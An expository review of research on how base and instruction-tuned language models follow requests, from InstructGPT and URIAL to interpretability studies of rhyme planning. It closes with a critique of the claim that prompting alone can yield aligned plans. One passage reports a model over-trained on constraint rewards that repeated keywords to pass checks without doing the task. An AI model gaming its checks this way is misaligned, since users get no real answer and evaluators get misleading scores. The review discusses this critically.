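| Rules for words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |

The best scores have since risen considerably. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. It still failed about one prompt in six, on requests that a careful person with time to check could usually meet. General ability doesn't guarantee a high score. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and that three current Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of the leaderboard's overall index.

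Newer tests are harder because they combine more constraints. *LIFT* lists a test with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds throughout that performance falls as constraints are added, including in image generators. In one study, their success rate fell from 83% with one concept to 8% with seven. If each concept independently had an 83% chance of success, all seven would succeed 27% of the time, so the added concepts either interfered with one another or were harder than the first.

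Other tests use instructions that conflict with how a model usually responds. In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a large instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 scored 85.4 on leaving the comments out of code, but only 21.7 on unconventional formatting and 21.9 on giving deliberately wrong answers. None of these tasks involves much counting, so the difficulty of a constraint also depends on how much it changes what the model would have written anyway. Asking for a pirate poem to be about ships and treasure changes very little.

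These scores all come from instruction-tuned models. Pyatkin and colleagues enter "na" for the untuned base models in their comparison because, they explain, models without a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, could not be evaluated. A tester could paste in the request as plain text, so this is more a choice of method than a real barrier. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of its small models on IFEval, but its best tuned model averaged only 31.3%. Neither study includes the original GPT-3.

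Pyatkin and colleagues found that base models can quickly learn to follow constraints. After training with the program's rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 87.8% on IFEval, and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 89.1% after the same training. This gives some support to OpenAI's "unlocks" claim. But the training used tens of thousands of prompts and changed the model's weights, so the result isn't evidence that a prompt alone would have been enough.

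### Who decides whether a poem is about pirates?

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that a word counter can determine whether a response follows an instruction to write fewer than 400 words. No program can determine in the same way whether a poem is about pirates. A test that counts words such as "ship" and "treasure" would pass a poem about a container port and fail a good one about an old man who regrets his years of robbery at sea.

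A model can also satisfy a count without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asked for the best price for a flower shop's plants and required certain keywords and some highlighting. The model, which they had trained too hard on constraints, repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. The extra training made the model meet more of the constraints, but GPT-4.1 rated its outputs lower than those from before the training on how well they answered the request itself.

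For this reason some researchers score each requirement separately. *Shaer* (2026), a study of Arabic poetry, gives separate scores for metre, the number of half-lines, and how well a poem fits the requested description. For length, it reports both the share of exact matches and a score that gives partial credit for near misses. A pirate poem could likewise get one score for being verse and another for its subject.

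A person or another language model still has to judge whether each poem is on the subject, and either can make mistakes. Suppose 30% of a model's poems are about pirates, and a lenient judge accepts 95% of those but also wrongly accepts 20% of the others because they mention a ship. The measured success rate would be 42.5%. A lenient judge inflates the scores of weak models most, because they write more off-topic poems that the judge could wrongly accept.

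Language models may be less reliable as judges of topic than of form. Walsh and colleagues (2024) found that models recognised fixed forms such as sonnets and sestinas accurately but had difficulty with forms defined by their topic, according to *Poller* (2026), a paper on models as judges of modern Chinese poetry. Identifying such a form isn't quite the same as judging whether a poem is about pirates, but both require deciding what the poem is about. *ComplexIF*, which uses a program to check format and a language model to judge meaning, found that the choice of judge affects the scores.

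An experimenter can make the test stricter by hiding the prompt and the title and asking judges to choose the poem's subject from four similar ones, such as pirates, fishermen, naval battles and buried treasure. If the poem only mentions a ship, judges should choose correctly about a quarter of the time. Judges who know the prompt asked for a poem about pirates will tend to look for them, and will probably find them more often.

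## Human ratings of base and instruction-tuned models

OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT included the full text of Jan Leike's Moon-landing example, in which the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The base GPT-3 responded with four more requests, all for a six-year-old and one repeating the phrase "in a few sentences". InstructGPT's full answer, which Linköping University reprints in teaching slides, is one sentence, although the request was for a few. Fortune (2022) also described the base model responding with requests on new topics, including climate change.

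The extra requests are a good prediction, since the prompt could easily come from a list of writing exercises. Suppose that 70% of pages containing the line continue with another request and 30% with an explanation. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average surprise of 0.88 bits when it predicts which will follow, compared with 3.05 bits for a model that assigns 95% to the explanation. On pages like these, next-token training therefore penalises a model for reliably giving the helpful explanation.

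The prompt also strongly influenced GPT-3's output, which kept the sentence pattern, the audience and the kind of topic, and failed only to do the task. A prompt can therefore strongly influence the output without producing what the user asked for.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the study behind InstructGPT, includes more pairs of responses. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French. Asked what a list in some computer code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options labelled A to D.

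The team also printed responses to five prompts, picked from 15 to show a range of tasks. GPT-3 failed at three of them. It continued a news article instead of summarising it in bullet points, finished a recipe instead of making a shopping list from it, and followed a definition of "serendipity" with three more definitions, each ending with the instruction to use the word in a sentence. It did answer three numbered questions placed after an article, though it got at least one wrong, and a question that began with "ELI5", internet shorthand for "explain like I'm five". The document-type account fits this split, because answers often follow numbered questions and ELI5 posts on the web. Five hand-picked prompts can't give a success rate, so the team used a much larger test to measure it.

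### How OpenAI made and tested InstructGPT

Most of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The test set contained 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts the team had not used in training. In a related set of prompts, contractors classed 46% as requests to generate text, 12% as open questions and 11% as brainstorming. About 26% of the prompts in that set's training portion contained an explicit constraint unrelated to safety.

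The team had to pay contractors to write the prompts for training the first InstructGPT, because users seldom sent instructions to the base GPT-3. The study's illustrative prompts for the base model include a numbered list of baby names that stops at "3." and a passage followed by "I summarized the above as:". In both, the user wrote the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. A bare request for a pirate poem, like GG10's, would have been unusual.

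OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict them. This supervised tuning used about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

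$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its supervised version, and the team mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-token training to limit the damage to other skills. The supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

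The contractors then compared responses from models at different stages of this process. The models were GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a prefix (a fixed text containing worked examples that the team put before every request), a version with only supervised tuning, and versions with reinforcement learning. Pairs of contractors agreed on which response was better 73% of the time.

### What the raters preferred

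The study gives exact figures for four direct comparisons between 175-billion-parameter models. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

| InstructGPT compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
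| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

Raters ranked GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the supervised version, and ranked the versions with reinforcement learning highest. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model can't have stored more knowledge than the large one, so much of its advantage must have come from responding in the way people wanted.

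A preference doesn't show whether either response did the task. Raters could prefer InstructGPT because GPT-3 had written another request instead of answering, or because both had answered and InstructGPT's answer was clearer. The instructions for the final ratings also put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks.

Raters separately judged whether each response attempted the correct instruction and whether it followed explicit constraints. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. These ratings matter most for the pirate claim, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows them only as bars in a chart, without printed values, and averages them over the three model sizes. They therefore don't give an exact success rate for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The highest mark on the scale for constraints is 50%, so even the best models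 probably didn't do much better than that.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The team therefore ran a second test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. To check whether InstructGPT had merely learned its trainers' preferences, the team also collected ratings from contractors who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the trainers did.

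The ratings may not measure everything people want from a poem. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* reports that customers preferred InstructGPT on average, but some found its responses significantly less creative than those of the pretrained models.

### How far a prefix gets

The prefix condition is the study's most direct test of conditioning, because the prefix changed GPT-3's responses without changing its weights. The same prefix came before every request, so it couldn't contain part of the answer to a particular one, as a prompt does when it includes the opening sentences of a parody for the model to continue.

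The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the prefix helped. A preference rate of 85% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and a rate of 71% to a difference of 0.90. If the models can be placed on one scale this way, the prefix closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, though given the error margins the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. On the same assumption, raters would have preferred GPT-3 with the prefix to GPT-3 without it about 70% of the time.

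A better prompt could probably have done more. Two members of the team each spent an hour trying out prefixes and submitted their best two, and the team used the one whose responses the reward model scored highest. Even so, GPT-3 with this prefix did about as well as the copies trained on a million academic examples. A user who wanted a pirate poem from the base model could therefore have improved the odds of getting one a good deal by putting a few requests with good responses first.

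The remaining gap shows that this prefix worked less well than OpenAI's training. A better prefix might have closed the gap, and later researchers put much more effort into finding one.

### A new ability or a more reliable one?

OpenAI argued that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Its benchmark results are mostly consistent with this. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, a test of reasoning about passages, and InstructGPT scored 15.2. In French-to-English translation, the score fell from 38.9 to 34.3. InstructGPT improved on some tests, including HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, where the score rose from 78.1% to 80.7%. If the training had made GPT-3 broadly more capable, one would expect more gains and fewer losses.

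If the abilities are already there, a good enough prompt should bring them out. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this with newer base models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They list the same failures that GPT-3 showed, such as repeating the question or adding further questions. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of a general description of a helpful assistant and three example requests with carefully written responses. They used the same prompt for every request. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the helpfulness scores.

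| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

With URIAL, all three base models scored higher than their developers' tuned versions. Llama-2-70B scored 4.60 with only one example. But Vicuna, another tuned version of Llama-2-7B, scored 4.43, higher than the base model did with URIAL.

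GPT-4's ratings may have been biased towards URIAL's style. Lin and colleagues wrote the example responses to resemble those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a summary, and then used GPT-4 to rate the results. Examples in a plainer style raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 3.05 to 3.32. However, GPT-based judgments agreed with people's in 88% of paired comparisons, and Lin and colleagues report that a separate human evaluation supported their conclusions. They say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and tasks where a model acts as an agent.

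Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model write a response, then, at each token, gave the base model the request and the response so far and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 examples with Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly near the start of the response and in stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However". Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

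That conclusion understates the difference for a user. At every position after the first, the base model was continuing a response the tuned model had already begun. In the Moon-landing example, GPT-3 would probably have continued well after "People went to the moon", but its own response started with "Explain". The comparison is good evidence that the base model can write the answer, but weak evidence that it will do so given only the prompt.

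Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, looked for the smallest change that makes a base model answer. In one experiment, they trained models on 1,030 good responses with the requests removed. In others, they trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. They also combined a base model, without further training, with three handwritten rules: slowly raise the chance of ending the text, penalise repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the responses from each method to those from the same base model with ordinary instruction tuning. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

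| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on school maths problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

The rules contain no information about recipes or poems, or about which response suits which request, so that knowledge must have come from the base model. The result of training on responses without requests also supports this conclusion, since that training never included a request together with its answer.

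Hewitt and colleagues explain this with a ranking test. Given a request, the base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response meant for a different request 80.4% of the time. After instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4%. A base model can rank the two responses correctly and still write neither if other text, such as another request, is more probable than both. In the Moon-landing case, GPT-3 may well have given a higher probability to an account of the Moon landing than to a tiramisu recipe, but an even higher one to a question about gravity.

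The ranking test is fairly easy. A response about tiramisu shares words with a request about tiramisu, so a model could often pass by matching topics without treating the request as a request. The training experiments have limits too. Each example in the poetry data paired a request, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title, with its poem, in a layout that marked where the response began. This could teach a model that the text after a request fulfils it, even if all the examples are poems. A win rate of 23% is far above the base model's 2.4% but well short of equality, so ordinary instruction tuning did add something.

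*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) measures ability more directly but provides little evidence about requests for writing. It tested 16 models on mathematics and medical calculations, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% without worked examples, and the tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to about four points, with the base version at 95.4% and the tuned version at 91.5%. On the medical calculations, most base models did better than their tuned versions, but the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat their base versions by 4.8 and 2.8 points.

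Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled the two kinds of model differently. They drew repeated random samples from the tuned models. For the base models, they forced each attempt to begin with a different likely first token and then took the most probable token at every later step. This could help base models a great deal if, as Lin and colleagues found, the two kinds of model differ most at the start of a response. With 20 different openings, at least one may lead to an answer. In the medical results, the base versions of two unrelated models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, also have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is odd and unexplained.

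Allowing 20 attempts also hides poor reliability, as does posting only the best of several poems. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20, but a user who tries once has only a 5% chance of getting a right answer. Munjal and colleagues' results can therefore support OpenAI's claim about existing abilities without showing that base models respond well to requests. The evidence from mathematics and writing suggests that tuning mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, which can determine whether a single request produces a pirate poem or a list of homework.

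### Chatbot text in newer base models

The studies by Lin, Hewitt and Munjal used base models released well after GPT-3, and these may have learned to answer requests in a way that GPT-3 could not have. People have posted many chatbot conversations on the web, and a crawl can collect them. Some developers also deliberately add requests paired with answers to the pretraining text, a practice that Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common. A model trained on such text is still a base model, but some of its training text came from models already trained to be helpful.

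The invented figures from the earlier pirate example show how this could matter. Pages where a request is followed by its poem had a weight of 0.3, and the chance of a pirate poem was about 0.32. Suppose chatbot transcripts make such pages three times as common. Their weight rises to 0.56 and the chance of a pirate poem to about 0.55, although the prompt and the training objective are the same. Success with a newer base model is therefore weaker evidence about what ordinary human writing could have taught GPT-3.

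Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B to reduce this problem, because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining text. Its results were close to those of Llama-2-7B, for which they had no such assurance. Deliberately added instruction data is therefore less likely to explain their findings, but OLMo's corpus could still contain chatbot conversations collected by accident.

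Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used OpenAI's davinci-002 because they could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on the output of other language models. They describe davinci-002 as the last available model of its family without reinforcement learning, and compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. It is a different model from text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model that Lu and colleagues tested on style and length. Davinci-002 is also newer than the original GPT-3 of 2020, so it is only a substitute for that model.

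Milička and colleagues gave each model the first 500 words of a text by a human writer and compared the style of its continuation with the rest of the original. The base models continued the text without any instruction. The tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue it. This is the reverse of the Moon-landing failure, in which GPT-3 continued a text when the user wanted an answer.

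That experiment tested style, so it doesn't show how often davinci-002 would write a poem when asked. A direct test would give the model the same request for a pirate poem many times, both on its own and after a fixed prefix with examples on other subjects. People who don't know which prompt was used would then count the poems about pirates.

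## Measurements inside the network

Researchers can count poems to measure how often a request works, but to learn how the word "pirates" affects the text twenty lines later, they change something inside the network, keep the prompt the same, and see what happens to the output. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its weights, so the evidence comes from other transformers, several of them base models.

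### How "pirates" reaches a later line

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vectors in a series of layers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position in the text as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the previous layer, $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of attention head $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds information from them in proportion to those weights.

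After the last layer, the network uses the last position's vector to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 4.6 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 100, which is the effect the pirate title had on "ship" in the earlier invented example.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a poem about pirates" and the poem so far is "The captain stood upon the". At first, the vector for the last "the" contains little beyond the word itself and its position. Attention heads can then add information from "captain", "upon" and "pirates". The vector at "pirates" may already contain information from "poem about", because heads at that position can use the words before it. These additions can give "deck" a high score.

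The word "pirates" stays available while it is in the context window, so the model can use it as directly when writing line twenty as when writing line one. The word also affects later lines indirectly, through words such as "captain" that are in the poem partly because of it. The architecture allows both routes, and measuring how much each one matters requires an intervention.

### Heads that continue a pattern

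*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one simple way that earlier text affects a prediction. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the induction head, uses that record to find the token that followed A last time and copies it. The team identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, so that a head couldn't pass the test by relying on familiar phrases.

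"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, these models became much better at using context. Their loss at the 500th token had been less than 0.22 bits lower than at the 50th, and this gap grew to about 0.58 bits. One-layer models improved little, because an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. They improved too when a change to the architecture made a single layer enough.

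Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this benefit from context. Olsson and colleagues did not run the removal test on their full-scale models, so their evidence for those models is mostly correlational. A follow-up, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), found that the heads emerge more slowly when the training context is longer.

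Induction heads could help explain some of GPT-3's failures. Once GPT-3 had begun a second request with "Explain the", copying would favour ending it with "to a 6 year old" again. Copying could also have kept the Forth Bridge sonnet repeating the same few lines. But an induction head that copies exact tokens can't get "ship" from a prompt that doesn't contain the word. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also match patterns by similar meaning, and they found some that do. Even so, the model must have learned the link from "pirates" to "ship" in training.

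### A vector that sets the task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) found that a single vector can replace the worked examples in a prompt. One of their prompts was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy word such as "Plum", so that the answer couldn't be in the vector, and saved the vector from a middle layer at the last arrow. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the saved vector at the arrow.

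The researchers repeated this for 18 tasks with seven open models, including GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. With the vector in place of examples, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without either, they reached only 10 to 20%. The inserted vector could also override examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the vector came from a task that changed them to "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

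Todd and colleagues traced such vectors to particular attention heads. They scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, which made the task unclear, and then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correct prompts. The heads that did most to bring back the right answer were the ones that carried information about the task. In GPT-J, the researchers added up the average outputs of the top 10 of its 448 heads to make a "function vector" for each task. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

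| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only questions that the model had answered correctly after ten good examples. The scores therefore measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. A model that can't do a task at all wouldn't gain the ability this way.

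The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence saying that a word "can be understood as a synonym for" something, it gave the opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. This is stronger evidence than a change in benchmark scores, because the task changed even though the visible text stayed the same.

These vectors are a plausible physical counterpart to the inferred document type in the theory, but nobody has shown that they encode probabilities over kinds of text. They came from prompts with worked examples, and most answers were about a word long, so a bare request for a poem may work differently. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) looks for function vectors in models that also process images, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for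 them in the task of understanding negated sentences, but both tasks are very different from writing poetry.

### Separating an instruction from its subject

The request for a pirate poem combines a task (write a poem) with a topic (pirates). The closest evidence that a network represents these two parts separately comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly available Anthropic model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a second network that approximates Haiku's internal computations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

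Researchers gave Haiku a sentence asking for the opposite of "small". When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated those for synonyms, Haiku produced a synonym of "small". When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced the opposite of "hot". Features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. So in this case the researchers could change the operation and the word it applied to separately. However, they had to activate the synonym features at about six times their normal strength, so the experiment doesn't show that Haiku normally uses them in quite this way.

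Evidence about the topic of a longer text is weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe work by Pochinkov that tries to read the topic of the next paragraph from a model's vectors just before the paragraph begins. They object that a vector can contain information the model doesn't use. One could test this directly with the pirate poem by running the request with "glaciers" in place of "pirates", saving the vectors at that word, and inserting them at the same position in a run of the original request. If the resulting poems were about ice, the model must have got the topic from the vectors at that position.

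### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A model could write rhyming verse by choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or by picking a likely rhyme first and writing towards it. Both methods could produce the same poem.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

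In a random sample of 25 poems, the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, and often changed the rest of the line to suit it. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but not that it always does. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Haiku has had training beyond next-token prediction, so we can't tell from this result alone what a base model would do.

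### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. They used a simpler method that doesn't require a second network. To change a poem's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's vectors over 85 lines with each ending, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at one token near the end of the first line.

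Given a first line ending with "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B, a Google model, completed the couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the intervention produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. The main exceptions were base models that already rhymed poorly. Base models were generally worse at rhyming than tuned ones and showed weaker signs of planning.

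The intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but that word also supplies the sound to rhyme with. Changing the vector there might be much like changing the word itself, which would affect even a model that improvises. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, and the effect there was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It also appeared in the base versions of both.

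In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two positions more directly. They took pairs of couplets whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied vectors from one run into the other. A swap succeeded if the second line then rhymed with the other run's word. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the vectors at one position in every layer.

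| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

A swap at the last word could redirect the rhyme in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. Ma and Rui could also use a simple classifier to predict the rhyme from the vector at the line break in the largest models of all three families. Qwen and Llama therefore had the information there but didn't noticeably use it. The study used only five pairs of couplets per model, with 20 samples each, but the difference between 67% and 2% is far too large to be sampling noise.

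Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line of a rhyming couplet, features that detect the end of a line of verse directed attention back to the first line, and the model retrieved the rhyming sound from there. They could change the rhyme by intervening on the first line, but the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

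Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, partly because they tested this differently. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the correct rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had been written to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen kept intervening while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the line itself. But meaning could explain some of Maar and colleagues' result. After a first line about the night, the second is likely to mention darkness or stars, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme.

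*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most direct negative result for base models, from tests of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The models never rhymed when given bare prompts, but rhymed 78% of the time after a prompt with a rhyming pattern. Activating a rhyme word's features at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole vector at the line break in every layer moved the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation of it, since Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

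These studies mostly agree if one distinguishes planning a rhyme from storing information about it. Many models, including small ones, keep information about the rhyming sound from the first line. Fewer use a plan at the line break. Gemma-3-27B does, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Why next-token training allows looking ahead

A model trained only to predict the next token can still learn to take later tokens into account, because people plan when they write, and predicting their next word sometimes requires a guess about what they are leading up to. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the following word is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". A model that anticipates the noun will have a lower loss on the article.

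Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of anticipation in Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Before the larger model produced the article, it already had active features for the coming noun, which was only two tokens ahead. Switching those features off made it less likely to choose "an". In mid-sized models that had wrongly chosen "a", raising the features to five times their usual strength often corrected the mistake.

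Training can also shape a vector to help later predictions. When attention heads at the end of a line read the vector at the line break, training on an error in predicting the rhyme also adjusts the weights that produced that earlier vector. Riechers and colleagues give a more general reason for a predictor to keep such information. Two beginnings of a text can have the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. For example, the second line of a poem might be equally likely to start with "and" whether the first line ends in "sea" or "night", but it needs a different rhyme in each case. A predictor that treated the two beginnings as the same would predict the rhyme less well.

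However, a transformer doesn't have to store that difference in a plan, because it can look back at "sea" or "night" when the rhyme is due. Most of Ma and Rui's models did this. Training also puts less pressure on a model to plan than actual writing would. If the model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models that have to continue from their own mistakes, as in some reinforcement learning, may face more pressure to plan.

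Next-token training therefore permits looking ahead and sometimes rewards it, but the distances in these experiments are short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their classifiers predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency. These experiments give no sign that the model plans a whole poem. Such planning would be closer to what GG10 meant by "makes sure".

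## From a poem about pirates to a plan that respects human values

GG10 used the pirate poem to support a larger claim, that people can get safe plans from a language model by asking for them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The text most likely to follow a request for an aligned plan is an aligned plan.
2. GPT-3 already keeps to constraints in its prompt, since it makes a requested poem about pirates be about pirates.
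3. A user can therefore condition a language model to be aligned by telling it to be.

The conclusion depends mainly on the first premise, which the second supports by analogy. GG10 imagined a future AI made of a language model and an agent that follows the model's instructions, and suggested having the model explain why its plans were aligned. GG10 accepted that mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, would remain a danger.

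GG10 tested the idea by asking GPT-3 for a plan to make as many pencils as possible that was "aligned to human values". GPT-3 answered in one sentence, proposing the most sustainable materials, the most efficient manufacturing and the most ethical distribution. GG10 conceded that the plan wasn't detailed enough to be useful, but thought it showed some basic understanding of human values. Even if such plans weren't perfectly aligned, GG10 wrote, "we can probably rule out extinction".

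The plan contains the right words but leaves out the hard part of the request. Making as many pencils as possible would eventually conflict with other uses people have for wood, land and money, and the plan includes no stopping point. Text-davinci-002 failed in a similar way when Lu and colleagues asked it to make readers angry and it explained that love can cause anger. Researchers who think alignment is hard have replied that they would have expected GPT-3 to give ethical-sounding answers to simple questions and never thought this was the difficult part.

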